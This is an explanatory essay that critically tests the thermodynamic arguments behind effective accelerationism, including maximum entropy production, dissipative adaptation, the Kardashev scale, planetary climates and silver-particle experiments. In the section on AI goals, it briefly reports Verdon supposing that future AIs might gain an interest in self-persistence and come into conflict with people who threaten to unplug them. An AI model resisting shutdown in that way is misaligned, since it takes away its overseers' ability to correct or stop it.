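Jezos relies on England for the first two steps. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the paper he cites as *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, the source of the two-outcome formula. In that formula, an outcome that reliably releases more heat is exponentially more likely, but only compared with outcomes that are equally accessible and cover equally many arrangements. Jezos leaves out these conditions. In a 2023 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said that configurations of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat are "exponentially more likely", and that the universe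 is therefore "biased towards certain futures".

The third step starts with replication. Many copies of a structure use up free energy faster than one, so Jezos expects thermodynamics to favour whatever copies itself well, and he treats evolution as an instance of this. Intelligence is a faster kind of adaptation. A species may need thousands of generations to adapt to a new food, but an animal that notices where the food grows can start eating it the same day.

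Jezos then moves from organisms to groups such as firms and states, which he calls "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. He thinks capitalism typically directs those resources to groups that are useful to civilisation as a whole. He therefore considers capitalism a form of intelligence, an idea he also finds in the philosopher Nick Land.

Jezos draws on a theorem in biology by Ronald Fisher to support his preference for markets over central control. As Jezos summarises it, average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. A similar calculation works for firms. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms growing at 10% a year and half from firms growing at 30%. Average growth is 20% in the first year and about 20.8% in the second, because the faster firms now make up more of the industry. If the two rates were 19% and 21%, average growth would still start at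 20% but rise only a hundredth as much. Jezos concludes that heavy regulation slows a civilisation's adaptation by making firms and technologies more alike.

### Machines and "zombies"

The fourth step applies to machines as much as to people. Jezos has no particular loyalty to biology, and he expects intelligence to need non-biological materials to spread to the stars, where most of the free energy is.

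One worry about such a future is that the machines might be "zombies", which act intelligently but experience nothing. Jezos answers that zombies would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage compared with conscious forms of intelligence. He posits that consciousness appears when intelligence passes some threshold of scale and complexity, and expects higher forms of intelligence to be better at finding and using resources.

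This answer works only if consciousness either helps a system capture energy or comes automatically with the abilities that do. Jezos doesn't argue for either. An experiment could in principle compare conscious and unconscious systems that were otherwise alike, but there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine.

### From a tendency to a duty

The fifth step is that people should promote this tendency. Jezos writes that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by embracing the thermodynamic bias towards greater and smarter civilisations. In practice, e/acc favours free markets, experimentation and little regulation of AI. The New Atlantis reports that Jezos and his co-founder, who goes by Bayeslord, have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare.

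Some of his reasons for opposing central control don't depend on thermodynamics, so they could be right even if the physical argument is wrong. He argues that regulators see only part of a chaotic economy and rely on models simple enough for people to understand, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy can compromise everything below.

By 2026, Verdon was placing more emphasis on persistence. On the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, he said that systems adapt to predict their environment so that they last longer, and that this goes together with capturing more free energy. He cited the neuroscientist Karl Friston and said that he was preparing work with people from Friston's lab. However, Friston's "free energy" is a statistical measure of how badly a system's model of the world fits what it senses. It isn't an amount of energy that can do work, so the connection with energy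 use needs a separate argument.

Verdon told Hsu that progress is tied to the second law and is therefore "inevitable". He described climbing the Kardashev scale as "our destiny" and advised an imagined young scientist to do whatever would most help civilisation climb it.

### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. As Han and colleagues define the levels, a Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives from its star, a Type II civilisation uses the star's whole output, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later suggested a formula for the values in between:

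K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is the power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so K is about 0.73, and each further tenth of a point requires ten times as much power. (Sagan's Type I, at 10¹⁶ watts, is easier to reach than the one Han and colleagues use, since about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight arrive at the Earth.)

Han and colleagues propose that Swenson's law of maximum entropy production drives civilisations up this scale. At each stage, they argue, the law favours the paths that use up free energy fastest. A civilisation that spreads to other planets and stars also escapes its earlier constraints. They call the ascent "not optional or cultural" for any long-lived technological civilisation.

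They see a parallel in their experiments with silver particles, where most of the heat production eventually moved from the particles to the circuit supplying them. Animals dissipate energy mainly inside their bodies, whereas people dissipate far more in factories, power plants and data centres.

The paper contains two timetables that do not match. In the first, humanity reaches Type I within 200 to 500 years, if it survives its current phase, and Type II another 3,000 to 10,000 years later. The second assumes that energy use keeps growing at about 1.5% a year, as it has for the past two centuries, and so doubles every 46 years. Humanity then reaches Type I around 2600, Type II around 4100 and Type III around 5600. The step from Type I to Type II takes 1,500 years, half the minimum in the first timetable. The Type III date also does not account for relativity, as Han and colleagues acknowledge.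 Nothing could cross a galaxy some 100,000 light years wide by then.

The growth rate in the second timetable comes from historical data, not MEP. If energy use grew by 1% a year instead, humanity would reach Type I around 2900. Swenson's law would at most give the direction of change, and a forecaster would still need another source for the rate.

Heat limits how much energy use can grow on Earth. If power plants released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, Earth would have to warm by roughly 50 °C to radiate the extra energy away. Han and colleagues suggest that energy-intensive work such as AI computing could move into space, and mention SpaceX's proposal to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.

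They speculate that, beyond Type II, MEP would favour computers that release almost no heat per operation. A civilisation using such computers would give off very little detectable waste heat while still producing entropy at the maximum possible rate. This makes the idea difficult to check with a telescope, because advanced civilisations with or without detectable waste heat would fit it.

### Technology as external entropy production

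Sawada and Toma use prehistory to reach a similar view of technology in *External Entropy Production and Human Evolution Toward Multi-Body Life*. They say external entropy production rose sharply about 2.5 million years ago, when the brains of human ancestors reached about 480 cubic centimetres and began to grow quickly. They describe the groups that cooperated to make tools and control fire as the start of a second, "multi-body" form of life, and they place AI at the end of a line of tools that began with worked stone.

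They estimate that external entropy production first grew at a rate of about 20 per million years, or a doubling every 35,000 years. This estimate depends on a guess that brain size was fluctuating by about 10 cubic centimetres at the start. If they had assumed 20 cubic centimetres, the rate would have been half as high.

Sawada and Toma also put humanity's external entropy production at more than two thousand times what human bodies produce. A rough check gives a much smaller figure. Eight billion people each give off about 100 watts of body heat, or 8 × 10¹¹ watts in total, and world energy use is about 25 times that. Both end up mostly as heat at ordinary temperatures, so the entropy ratio is similar. A factor of 25 is still a large change from an ancestor without fire.

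### Energy use, AI goals and duties

Any of these three claims could be true without the others: civilisation will use more energy, AI systems will want to capture it, and people ought to help. It is easy to treat each as following from the one before.

The claim about energy use would gain support if MEP or dissipative adaptation correctly predicted something that ordinary economics did not. Past growth in energy use is weak evidence because people's desire for warm homes and fast transport would also have produced it. Stronger evidence would come from an industry in which prices, regulation and better machines all pointed to lower energy use. If physicists used either theory to predict a higher level, and the industry's energy use rose to that level, economists could not easily explain the result. Physicists would need several such successes because one might be luck.

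A forecast about AI needs a further assumption, because a system can become more intelligent without using more energy. Verdon himself wants to maximise the power civilisation uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets per watt, and he hopes to raise intelligence per watt 10,000-fold with new hardware. Such hardware could do all of today's AI work with a ten-thousandth of the electricity, so AI's total energy use would rise only if people then wanted more than 10,000 times as much AI.

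We also cannot infer what AI systems will want from their growing energy use. A data centre can draw more electricity every year while the model running in it has no preference about electricity. Verdon accepts that current AIs have "little to no interest in self-persistence", because they start up, do some work with the help of notes, and shut down. He told Manifold that this could change, and that people who threatened to unplug them might then provoke a conflict.

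To show that thermodynamics shapes the goals of AI systems, researchers would need to find that systems trained for very different purposes all came to seek energy, even when energy did not help with their tasks and their training had not rewarded seeking it. Finding an AI that acquired electricity to finish a job would not be enough, because ordinary planning explains that, just as it explains why a driver stops for petrol.

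The recommendation to accelerate AI development depends on values as well as facts, so someone who doesn't share Verdon's values could accept every forecast and still want to slow down. Verdon rejects the aim of maximising pleasure and minimising suffering, which he associates with the effective altruism movement. He regards pleasure and pain as noisy signals of an organism's chance of surviving, and would rather promote persistence directly, with free-energy capture as an objective measure of progress. Even someone who agrees with him would need evidence that faster AI development makes civilisation last longer, since a civilisation could grow quickly and then collapse.

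Not all the physicists who make these forecasts draw Verdon's conclusion. Sawada and Toma blame external entropy production for global warming, and hope that understanding its origins will help people counter it. Han and colleagues point out that a Dyson sphere, a structure built around the Sun to capture its light, would reduce the sunlight reaching the Earth and make other life here much less likely to survive. They present this as an example of competition, in which one structure uses up the energy that others need.

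If progress is inevitable, it is also unclear why anyone needs to promote it. Verdon answers that nobody can stop the process as a whole, but people and countries can choose whether to be part of it, and those who hold back will fade away. He sums this up as "accelerate or die". He also thinks that expecting a good future makes one more likely, but if beliefs can change the outcome, thermodynamics has not already fixed it. The warning about holding back is practical advice for people who want their families, companies or ideas to last. Supporting it would require evidence of how cautious and fast-moving societies fare, including whether the fast-moving ones survive their own technology.

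## Do systems settle where entropy production is greatest?

Han and colleagues base their claim that civilisation will climb the Kardashev scale on a law they tested with silver particles in alcohol. Older support for the steady-state version of MEP comes from the climates of Earth, Mars and Saturn's moon Titan. These climates are the best evidence for MEP because physicists can calculate the state in which entropy production is greatest and compare it with measurements.

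### A planet with two boxes

A simple model divides a planet into two boxes of equal area, one around the equator and one around the poles. If no heat flows between them, sunlight keeps the first at 300 K and the second at 240 K, a difference of 60 K. Each box radiates 2 watts per square metre more for every kelvin it warms. If winds and ocean currents carry F watts per square metre from the warm box to the cold one, the warm box cools by F/2 kelvins, the cold box warms by F/2, and the difference shrinks to 60 − F.

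For each square metre, this flow produces entropy at the rate

F × (1/T_cold − 1/T_warm) = F × (60 − F) / (T_cold × T_warm)

The product of the two temperatures hardly changes, so the rate peaks almost exactly at F = 30, where F × (60 − F) is greatest.

| Heat flow (W per m²) | Temperature difference (K) | Entropy production (mW/K per m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 40 | 11.0 |
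| 30 | 30 | 12.4 |
| 40 | 20 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

MEP therefore predicts a heat flow of 30 watts per square metre, which halves the temperature difference to 30 K. In this model, the predicted difference is half of what it would be without transport, whatever the atmosphere is like.

The peak is broad. A planet with a flow of 20 or 40 produces nearly 90% of the maximum, although the temperature difference is 40 K in the first case and 20 K in the second. A fair test should compare temperatures or heat flows rather than entropy production, because many climates would come close to the maximum.

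### Earth, Titan and Mars

Paltridge's 1975 model works in the same way, with ten latitude bands and variable cloud cover in each. Radiation physics gives the energy each band absorbs and emits, but no simple law gives the heat that moving air and water carry between bands. Modellers often assume that this heat diffuses from warm to cold, and fit the rate to observations. Paltridge instead chose the flows that maximised entropy production, requiring only that the gains and losses of all the bands add up to zero. Herbert and Paillard (2013), in *Predictive use of the Maximum Entropy Production principle*, write that his temperatures, clouds and heat flows agree strikingly with observations.

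Paltridge found this rule more or less by trial and error, according to the planetary scientist Ralph Lorenz in *The Lucky Engine* (2025). The Earth is a weak test of it, because Paltridge could have kept trying rules until one fitted. Titan and Mars are better tests, and in 2001 Lorenz and three colleagues found that the temperature differences between equator and pole on both worlds were also consistent with maximum entropy production.

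The result for Titan is more surprising. In the two-box model, entropy production peaks when each kelvin of temperature difference drives a flow of 1 watt per square metre, half the extra radiation that a box emits per kelvin. Lorenz gives a value of about 1 for the Earth and about 0.01 for Titan. A cold body radiates much less extra heat for each kelvin it warms, so MEP predicts much weaker heat transport on Titan. Scaling the Earth's value to Titan's air pressure and rotation would not have led to this prediction.

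### Rotation and missing atmospheres

Meteorologists object that Paltridge's calculation leaves out factors they know to be important, such as the density of the air and the planet's rotation rate, which strongly affects how the atmosphere carries heat. The rule clearly fails for a planet with no atmosphere or ocean. Nothing would carry heat to the poles, so the two-box planet would keep its full temperature difference of 60 K, not the 30 K that MEP predicts. Herbert and Paillard add that no theory justifies the rule and that its success on Earth might be a coincidence.

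Lorenz replies that rotation and density determine which kinds of circulation are possible, and that the climate results from a mixture of them. In his two-box model, winds speed up when the heat flow generates more mechanical work than friction uses up, and slow down when it generates less. With the friction he assumes for a large, smooth circulation, the heat flow settles at about 52 watts per square metre. With small, turbulent eddies alone, it would settle at about 11. The heat flow generates the most work at about 32, and a suitable mixture of the two kinds of circulation can settle there. Lorenz counts the possible mixtures and finds that more of the steady ones lie near this peak than far from it.

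This explains why airless planets are exceptions, since at least one circulation must have low enough friction to reach the peak. But a modeller then has to know something about a planet's winds before deciding whether MEP applies. The count also assumes that the climate spends equal time in each mixture, but the dynamics don't guarantee this. A broad peak also makes high values common even if the system has no tendency to maximise anything. If every flow from 0 to 60 were equally likely on the two-box planet, entropy production would exceed half its maximum 71% of the time.

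Three worlds are also a very small sample, and each provides little more than one number to match. Exoplanets could eventually add more cases, but for the foreseeable future astronomers will see them only as points of light.

Another worry is that Paltridge's model contains many adjustable assumptions about clouds and surface heat. *Present and Last Glacial Maximum climates as states of maximum entropy production* (2011) describes a model with as few such assumptions as possible. It leaves out Paltridge's cloud variable and applies MEP to vertical as well as horizontal heat flow. Herbert and Paillard compared a model of this kind with a full climate simulation from the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace (IPSL).

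| | Average surface temperature before industrialisation | Cooling at the height of the last ice age |
|---|---|---|
| MEP, fixed water vapour | 22.3 to 22.9 °C | 1.8 to 2.0 °C |
| MEP, water vapour that responds to temperature | 19.9 °C | 2.9 °C |
| Full IPSL simulation | 15.7 °C | 2.5 °C |

The MEP model reproduced the transport of heat towards the poles well for such a simple model. The basic version was about 7 °C too warm on average, mostly over cloudy or high regions, and a rough allowance for clouds and altitude accounts for most of the error. The comparison is not fully independent, because the MEP model used ground reflectivity from the IPSL simulation. Entropy production can also have several peaks when water vapour responds to temperature. Herbert and Paillard restrict the calculation to one branch of solutions, so the result depends on that choice as well as on MEP.

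Horizontal heat flow also produces only a small part of the atmosphere's entropy. According to the review *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (2021), the largest contributions come from water vapour mixing with dry air, evaporation and freezing away from equilibrium, and friction on falling rain. Even if the heat flow between equator and poles maximises its own entropy production, the atmosphere's total could be far from a maximum.

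The review concludes that the physical basis of MEP "remains unclear" and that its use for the climate is speculative. Lorenz, who is sympathetic to the idea, writes that it "has yet to find a secure footing". Some researchers still use MEP in place of calculating turbulent heat flows, which is difficult. *A Maximum Entropy Production Hypothesis for Time Varying Climate Problems*, for example, uses it this way to model the seasons.

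### Chains of silver

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because physicists can repeat them. Han and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, filled a small glass vial with isopropanol and silver particles, either nanowires or flakes. They dipped two steel needles into the liquid, 6 millimetres apart, and connected them to a power supply through a series resistor that limits the current. The electric field polarises the particles and draws them into chains. When a chain bridges the gap between the needles, the vial's resistance drops sharply within about a millisecond.

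With a supply voltage V and a series resistance R, the current cannot exceed V/R, even if the chain conducts perfectly. The whole circuit therefore produces entropy at a rate of at most V²/(RT), where T is the room temperature. At 80 volts and 500,000 ohms, the limits are 0.16 milliamperes and 43 microwatts per kelvin.

Han and colleagues report 21 runs with a single vial of flakes. The final current averaged 96.6% of the maximum and ranged from 85.4% to 99.7%. They included only runs in which a chain formed. Flakes formed no chains below 40 volts, and some vials of nanowires never formed one because the silver sank to the bottom first. They conclude that the tendency towards the maximum is probabilistic and may need a strong enough drive.

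In another 15 runs, they connected two vials of flakes in parallel. In 14 of these, only one vial ended with a working chain. In a typical run at 80 volts, a chain formed in one vial after about 19 seconds, and the current through the other dropped almost to zero. In a run at 130 volts, however, the first chain broke after more than two minutes and a chain formed in the other vial. At 300 volts, both vials kept their chains, carrying 54% and 44% of the maximum current.

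The final current in the paired runs averaged 97.6% of the maximum. Han and colleagues suggest that competition may bring the circuit slightly closer to its limit, but the difference of one percentage point is well within the variation between runs.

Bezryadin, one of the authors, had previously worked on carbon nanotubes in similar circuits. Those experiments also produced conducting chains, which broke in avalanches when they overheated. The avalanches stopped once the chains conducted so well that the supply circuit dissipated more power than they did. Some clouds of nanotubes moved in a coordinated, animal-like way. In both the nanotube and silver experiments, chains formed much sooner at higher voltages. Doubling the voltage across the nanowires made chains form about a hundred times sooner, although the time could also vary a hundredfold at a single voltage.

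### What circuit theory already predicts

If the finished chain has resistance r and the series resistor has resistance R, Ohm's law gives the current as a fraction R/(R + r) of the maximum. An average of 96.6% means that r is about 3.5% of R, or 17,600 ohms when R is 500,000 ohms. With the same chain, the current would be only 50% of the maximum if the series resistor were 17,600 ohms, and 99.6% if it were 5 million ohms. A result near 100% therefore shows that the silver chain has much less resistance than the resistor the experimenters chose.

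Ohm's law also explains why a chain usually forms in only one of the two vials. Vials in parallel have the same voltage across them, apart from a small drop in the resistors that measure the current. Before any chain forms, that voltage is nearly the full supply voltage. Once a chain forms, almost all of the supply voltage drops across the series resistor instead. In the single-vial runs, the reported currents imply that less than 7 volts remained across each finished chain. If the flakes in the other vial need at least 40 volts to start a chain, they are unlikely to form one.

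Han and colleagues give the same explanation, but present it as the mechanism behind Swenson's law, which holds that systems use up a potential as fast as their constraints allow. The circuit would behave this way without any such law. Because the two vials are nominally identical, there is no way to tell in advance which will produce entropy faster, and the outcome depends on which vial's chain happens to form first.

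The final state does not have the highest possible entropy production either. Two parallel chains of 17,600 ohms each would bring the circuit to 98.3% of its limit, compared with 96.6% for one. Han and colleagues accept that the steady-state principle would favour two chains unless one adds a constraint for the competition. They see this as a reason to prefer Swenson's version.

To test Swenson's law separately from Ohm's law, an experimenter would need two different kinds of path and a way to calculate which one uses up the potential faster. Ordinary kinetics would also have to favour the slower path. If the system repeatedly took the faster path anyway, the result would be hard to explain without something like Swenson's law.

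### Which entropy production?

A load and its whole circuit produce the most entropy under different conditions, as the example of the 12-volt supply with internal resistance showed. The table gives figures for a 10-volt supply connected in series with a 100-ohm resistor and a sample whose resistance can change.

| Sample's resistance | Current | Power dissipated in the sample | Power dissipated in the whole circuit |
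|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ohms | 0.02 A | 0.16 W | 0.2 W |
| 100 ohms | 0.05 A | 0.25 W | 0.5 W |
| 25 ohms | 0.08 A | 0.16 W | 0.8 W |
| 0 | 0.1 A | 0 | 1 W |

The sample's own dissipation peaks when its resistance matches the resistor's, and the total is then only half its maximum.

In the silver experiments, the flakes passed through the matching point and continued towards the maximum for the whole circuit. A vial at the average score of 96.6% dissipates only about 13% of its own maximum. But in one run with nanowires, the vial's resistance fell to about that of its resistor and stayed near it until the measurement ended, more than an hour after the start. That vial dissipated almost as much as it could, while the whole circuit stayed near half its limit. Someone who chose which maximum to use after seeing the results could count both as successes for MEP.

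The climate evidence has the same problem. In the two-box planet, the heat flow F corresponds to the current, and the original difference of 60 K to the supply voltage. Radiation acts like the series resistor, because a larger flow leaves a smaller temperature difference. Paltridge's rule maximises F × (60 − F), which corresponds to the power dissipated in the sample, whereas the flakes approached the maximum for the whole circuit. A planet that behaved like the flakes would have a heat flow of about 58 watts per square metre and a difference of only 2 K between the tropics and the poles. The two best pieces of evidence for MEP therefore support maximising different quantities, and nobody could have predicted either result from the other.

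### Fixed voltage or fixed current

Even when everyone agrees on which parts to count, the constraint can turn a maximum into a minimum. A 1-ohm resistor and a 2-ohm resistor connected in parallel across 2 volts carry 2 amperes and 1 ampere, and dissipate 4 watts and 2 watts, for a total of 6 watts.

Suppose first that the total current is fixed at 3 amperes. Splitting it equally would dissipate 6.75 watts, and sending all of it through the smaller resistor would dissipate 9 watts. The actual split dissipates 6 watts, the least possible.

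Ziegler's constraint instead fixes the voltage and requires the heat released to match the power supplied. Under this constraint, the real currents give the maximum dissipation, as they did for the 2.4-ohm and 4.8-ohm resistors. Equal currents of 1.33 amperes, for example, would dissipate only 5.33 watts.

Bruers considers the minimum principle stronger than Ziegler's because the states it compares can occur while a circuit is settling, whereas most of the combinations Ziegler compares never occur.

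The same reversal happens in systems that organise themselves. The nLab wiki quotes David Lyon, whose doctoral adviser studied conducting spheres that roll through a thick, poorly conducting liquid at high voltage. The forces on the spheres always act to reduce the resistance. This raises entropy production at constant voltage and lowers it at constant current. Convection likewise raises entropy production if the temperature difference is fixed, because it increases the heat flow, but lowers it if the heat flow is fixed, because it reduces the temperature difference.

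A tendency to lower resistance would describe both of Lyon's cases better than a tendency to produce entropy. It also fits the silver chains. Once a chain conducts well, the series resistor keeps the current almost constant, so lowering the chain's resistance further reduces the entropy produced inside the vial.

### Ziegler's principle beyond the linear regime

Matteo Polettini's *Fact-checking Ziegler's maximum entropy production principle beyond the linear regime* proves the principle near equilibrium and gives a counterexample farther away. The proof holds the forces fixed and compares possible laws of conduction. Entropy production is lower when the cross-terms that link two flows are unequal than when they are equal, so maximising it gives Onsager's symmetry. Even near equilibrium, the principle fails wherever Onsager's relations do, as in a magnetic field.

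The counterexample resembles Onsager's substance with three forms, A, B and C. Each form changes into each of the others at the same rate, so at equilibrium there are equal amounts of all three. If the substance instead starts with 1.5 units of A, 0.5 of B and 1 of C, and each rate is 1 per second, then A loses a net 1 unit per second to B and 0.5 to C, or 1.5 in total. C gains a net 0.5 from A and loses a net 0.5 to B, so its overall net flow is zero.

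In units of Boltzmann's constant, the force between two forms is the logarithm of the ratio of their amounts. The force from A to B is ln(1.5/0.5) = 1.10, and the force from C to B is ln(1/0.5) = 0.69. Ziegler's formula gives the first force correctly but gives 0.76 for the second, which is about 10% too high. If the amounts are 1.05, 0.95 and 1, much closer to equilibrium, the error is about 1%.

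Martyushev and Seleznev exclude independent processes, but that does not rule out this case, because the three forms exchange material and the entropy production does not split into separate terms for each flow. They could still exclude it as too simple, as they do other small reaction networks. Polettini shows that beyond the linear regime, Ziegler's principle imposes a long series of conditions on how forces depend on flows. He expects systems that satisfy them to be very rare, if any exist outside a few special cases.

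### How each version fares

Ziegler's principle correctly recovers the linear laws where Onsager's relations hold, but it is false as a general law for systems far from equilibrium.

The steady-state principle also fails as a general law. Bruers describes a nonlinear circuit that works like a food chain. One variable increases the current, as grazing animals might speed up the flow of energy through a meadow, and a second variable limits the first, as predators would. If all the constants in his equations are 1 and the supply voltage is 4, the circuit has three steady states, with entropy production of 8, 10.7 and 12. Only the state with 10.7, in which both variables are active, is stable. The state with 12 has no "predators", and even a small number of them would grow and push the circuit out of it.

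A narrower version might still hold, in which an atmosphere with enough possible circulations tends to maximise the entropy production of its horizontal heat flow. Results for Titan and Mars give this some support. Drawing the boundary around part of a system might be the right approach more generally, but Polettini reports that he has long tried, without success, to find suitable boundaries in simpler networks. Maximising over the whole system is unpromising. *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production* shows that a network's entropy production is greatest, and in theory infinite, at the instant when an empty state begins to fill from others, so no steady state can maximise it.

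The silver experiments give Swenson's law little support, because circuit theory predicts the same results. The recorded voltages do not fall smoothly as a chain forms, and the current drops when a chain breaks. Because the law is a claim about the fastest path at every moment, it has to explain these setbacks without adding a new constraint for each one. If "constraints" includes whatever held a chain back or broke it, the law is compatible with almost any outcome.

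Lotka's and Odum's principles are about competition between living things, so neither the planets nor the circuits test them directly. The flakes in the circuit did not stay at the matching point, where a load would receive the most power. But a chain of silver flakes does no useful work and leaves no offspring, so this result is only weak evidence about organisms.

As a method of inference, MEP has produced useful estimates of heat transport from very few inputs. Herbert and Paillard's model is a good example, and its errors pointed to the clouds and mountains it left out.

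## Does driven matter come to absorb more energy?

The studies of climates and silver chains test claims about how fast a system produces entropy, whereas dissipative adaptation concerns the work a system absorbed and dissipated while it took shape. Popular accounts turned this into the stronger claim that driven matter absorbs more and more energy. A test can support dissipative adaptation and contradict the popular version, since a structure that took a lot of work to form may then absorb very little.

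A full test would measure how much work a system absorbs on many paths to each outcome, and how easily it returns from that outcome. Researchers can do this in a small simulation, but it is very hard with real matter. Experimenters have mostly measured simpler quantities, such as an electric current or a resonant frequency.

### Twenty-five reacting chemicals

England's group designed two computer simulations to test the idea and published both in July 2017. *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks* (Horowitz and England, 2017) reports one of them, which followed a mixture of 25 chemicals. Horowitz and England chose at random which chemicals reacted, how fast, and how much of each was present at the start. Outside energy sources pushed some of the reactions forward, as sunlight does when it makes ozone in the atmosphere.

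The strength of this push, or forcing, depended on the concentrations in the mixture and could shift abruptly when they changed. Only rare combinations of concentrations gave strong forcing. Horowitz and England wanted strong forcing to be rare because living things are similarly unusual. A bacterium can use the energy around it, but most other arrangements of the same atoms could not.

Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) reports that the mixtures reached states of extreme forcing (the 99th percentile among all possible outcomes) four times as often as expected. If chance alone would put 1% of the mixtures in these states, about 4% reached them. The physicist Michael Lässig of the University of Cologne pointed out that they also got there quickly.

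This is good evidence that a bias towards strong forcing can arise without natural selection. But the bias was towards extremes in general, including unusually weak forcing. Many mixtures settled to equilibrium and absorbed no work. England said that a mixture is not guaranteed to acquire an exceptional structure. Lässig called the work a case study of one set of rules in a relatively small system, and thought it might be too early to say whether the result generalises.

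### Particles that resonate with the drive

The other simulation tested England's idea that a drive of one frequency should favour structures that resonate at that frequency. In the simplest case, a single particle on a spring absorbs about 100 times as much power when its natural frequency matches the drive as it would if the spring were twice as stiff, assuming a damping rate a tenth of the drive frequency.

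Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, simulated particles jostling in a fluid, forming and breaking bonds, under a periodic driving force. The bonds rearranged until the collection resonated with the drive. Perunov and colleagues had announced this result in 2014, reporting that the drive's frequency determined where the mixture's resonance peaked. Kachman and colleagues add that the resonant structures' higher absorption was key to stabilising them. This is the clearest case in which both claims hold, since the particles absorbed more work and the extra work helped keep them in that state.

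Marsh also quotes their description of the opposite case, in which high absorption in the past had made a change irreversible but "the outcome states are less capable of absorbing work than their predecessors".

Both results fit England's hypothesis, because in both the particles absorbed energy, changed their bonds and lost the energy as heat. A structure's resonance can last if the bonds that produce it survive the shaking or re-form quickly, but if hard shaking breaks them, the bonds will keep changing until the particles hardly respond to the drive. England's two-outcome formula is correct in either case, so predicting whether absorption will rise or fall requires studying the bonds.

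### Beads in oil

In the most striking laboratory example, Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015), in *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*, looked for organism-like behaviour in simple matter. They placed 10 to 60 metal beads, often 20, in a dish of thick oil. Each bead was 4 millimetres across. An electrode about 4 centimetres above the oil supplied 15,000 to 30,000 volts, and a metal ring in the dish carried the current to ground.

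The beads gather into strings that grow towards the ring. When one string touches the ring, a tree with swaying branches forms and the current jumps. At 26,000 volts, a current of 50 microamperes (within the experiments' range) dissipates 1.3 watts and produces entropy at about 4 milliwatts per kelvin. Repeated runs at the same voltage gave trees of very different shapes but almost the same final rate of entropy production.

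Kondepudi and colleagues then interfered with the trees in several ways:

- They used two plastic gates to hold the foot of a tree in a part of the ring where it drew less current. When they opened a gate, the tree moved to a place where it drew more.
- They tilted the dish by 5 degrees for 5 seconds to knock a tree out of its preferred place. It moved back.
- They coated part of the ring with a material of high resistance. A tree that reached the edge of the coating backed away.
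- They arranged 20 beads as several small trees, such as ten pairs, and tilted the dish repeatedly. The beads tended to regroup into longer trees, which carry more current.

These experiments do test for a tendency towards higher current, because the trees could have stayed put or moved the other way. They are much weaker tests of dissipative adaptation. Kondepudi and colleagues measured how much entropy a tree produces at each moment, but England's formula depends on the heat released while an arrangement forms. In a finished tree, charge flows to ground and leaves the beads much as they were, and the heat from such a repeating cycle cancels out of the formula. Kondepudi and colleagues mention England's work only at the end of their paper, where they say it agrees with what they saw.

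The bead experiments also do not show that entropy production is the quantity that matters. The voltage was fixed, so a tree that lowers its resistance also produces more entropy. Kondepudi and colleagues acknowledge that they could have described the same behaviour in terms of current or resistance, and say they chose entropy production because it applies to every nonequilibrium system. Repeating the tests at a fixed current would separate lower resistance from higher entropy production, as it does in Lyon's account of similar spheres.

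Earlier teams had used this type of apparatus to argue for the opposite principle, evolution towards minimum dissipation. They worked with 400 to 1,200 smaller beads, which settled into still, branching patterns. Kondepudi and colleagues object that this theory was too general to predict how the beads move. But they have no replacement, and they consider an exact calculation practically impossible because the beads, the electric field and the flowing oil all affect one another.

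Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020), in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, describe a second system, pellets of the chemical benzoquinone floating on water. As a pellet dissolves, it changes the surface tension around it, which pushes it along. Several pellets form a flock that tends to move towards cleaner water, where they dissolve faster and produce more entropy. The flock also moves towards a hot probe and away from a cold one.

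The same paper gives a simple counterexample. Under a constant voltage, an ordinary resistor warms up, its resistance rises and its entropy production falls. If a resistor on the earlier 12-volt supply warmed from 300 K to 330 K and its resistance rose from 2.4 to 2.7 ohms, its entropy production would fall from 0.2 W/K to about 0.16 W/K. Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon describe themselves as "largely agnostic" about whether maximum entropy production drives biological evolution.

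### Light, shaking and sound

In 2015 England suggested that dissipative adaptation might explain the results of several experiments that other teams had carried out for their own reasons. In one, silver nanoparticles in infrared laser light with a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres assembled into clumps 50 to 100 nanometres across, whose shapes depended on the light's frequency and polarisation. The clumps resonated at longer wavelengths than separate particles did, closer to the wavelength of the laser. England said that one could read this as tentative support.

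This evidence is tentative because silver particles that come close together usually resonate at longer wavelengths, whatever light is shining on them. Clumping alone would therefore shift their resonance towards that of an infrared laser. A more informative test would be to change the colour of the light and see whether the resonance shifts to match. Perunov and colleagues cite results of this kind for silver nanorods, and call their own simulation highly suggestive of them. Even if the resonance did match, researchers would have to rule out a direct optical explanation, since light pushes and pulls on small particles more strongly near a resonance.

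Another of England's examples involves ring-shaped molecules that stack into fibres. A fibre grows at its ends, so one that snaps in two has four growing ends instead of two. When the experimenters shook the mixture for days, fibres made from six-part rings could compete with fibres made from seven-part rings, which normally grow faster. England suggests the six-part fibres are better at absorbing work from the shaking because they snap more easily. This is a good example of a drive favouring structures that respond to it. But growth and breakage rates are enough to explain the result, and the argument doesn't involve the amount of heat released.

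An experiment with sound, which Berkeley Lab reported in June 2017, came closer to being a planned study of adaptation. Chad Ropp, Nicolas Bachelard and colleagues mounted pieces of drinking straw on flat plastic and floated them on a shallow pool of glycerin and water inside a 2-metre acrylic tube. A computer speaker played a steady 4-kilohertz tone into the tube. The floats drifted at about a centimetre a minute and settled into an unevenly spaced pattern within ten minutes. When the researchers broke up the pattern, it formed again.

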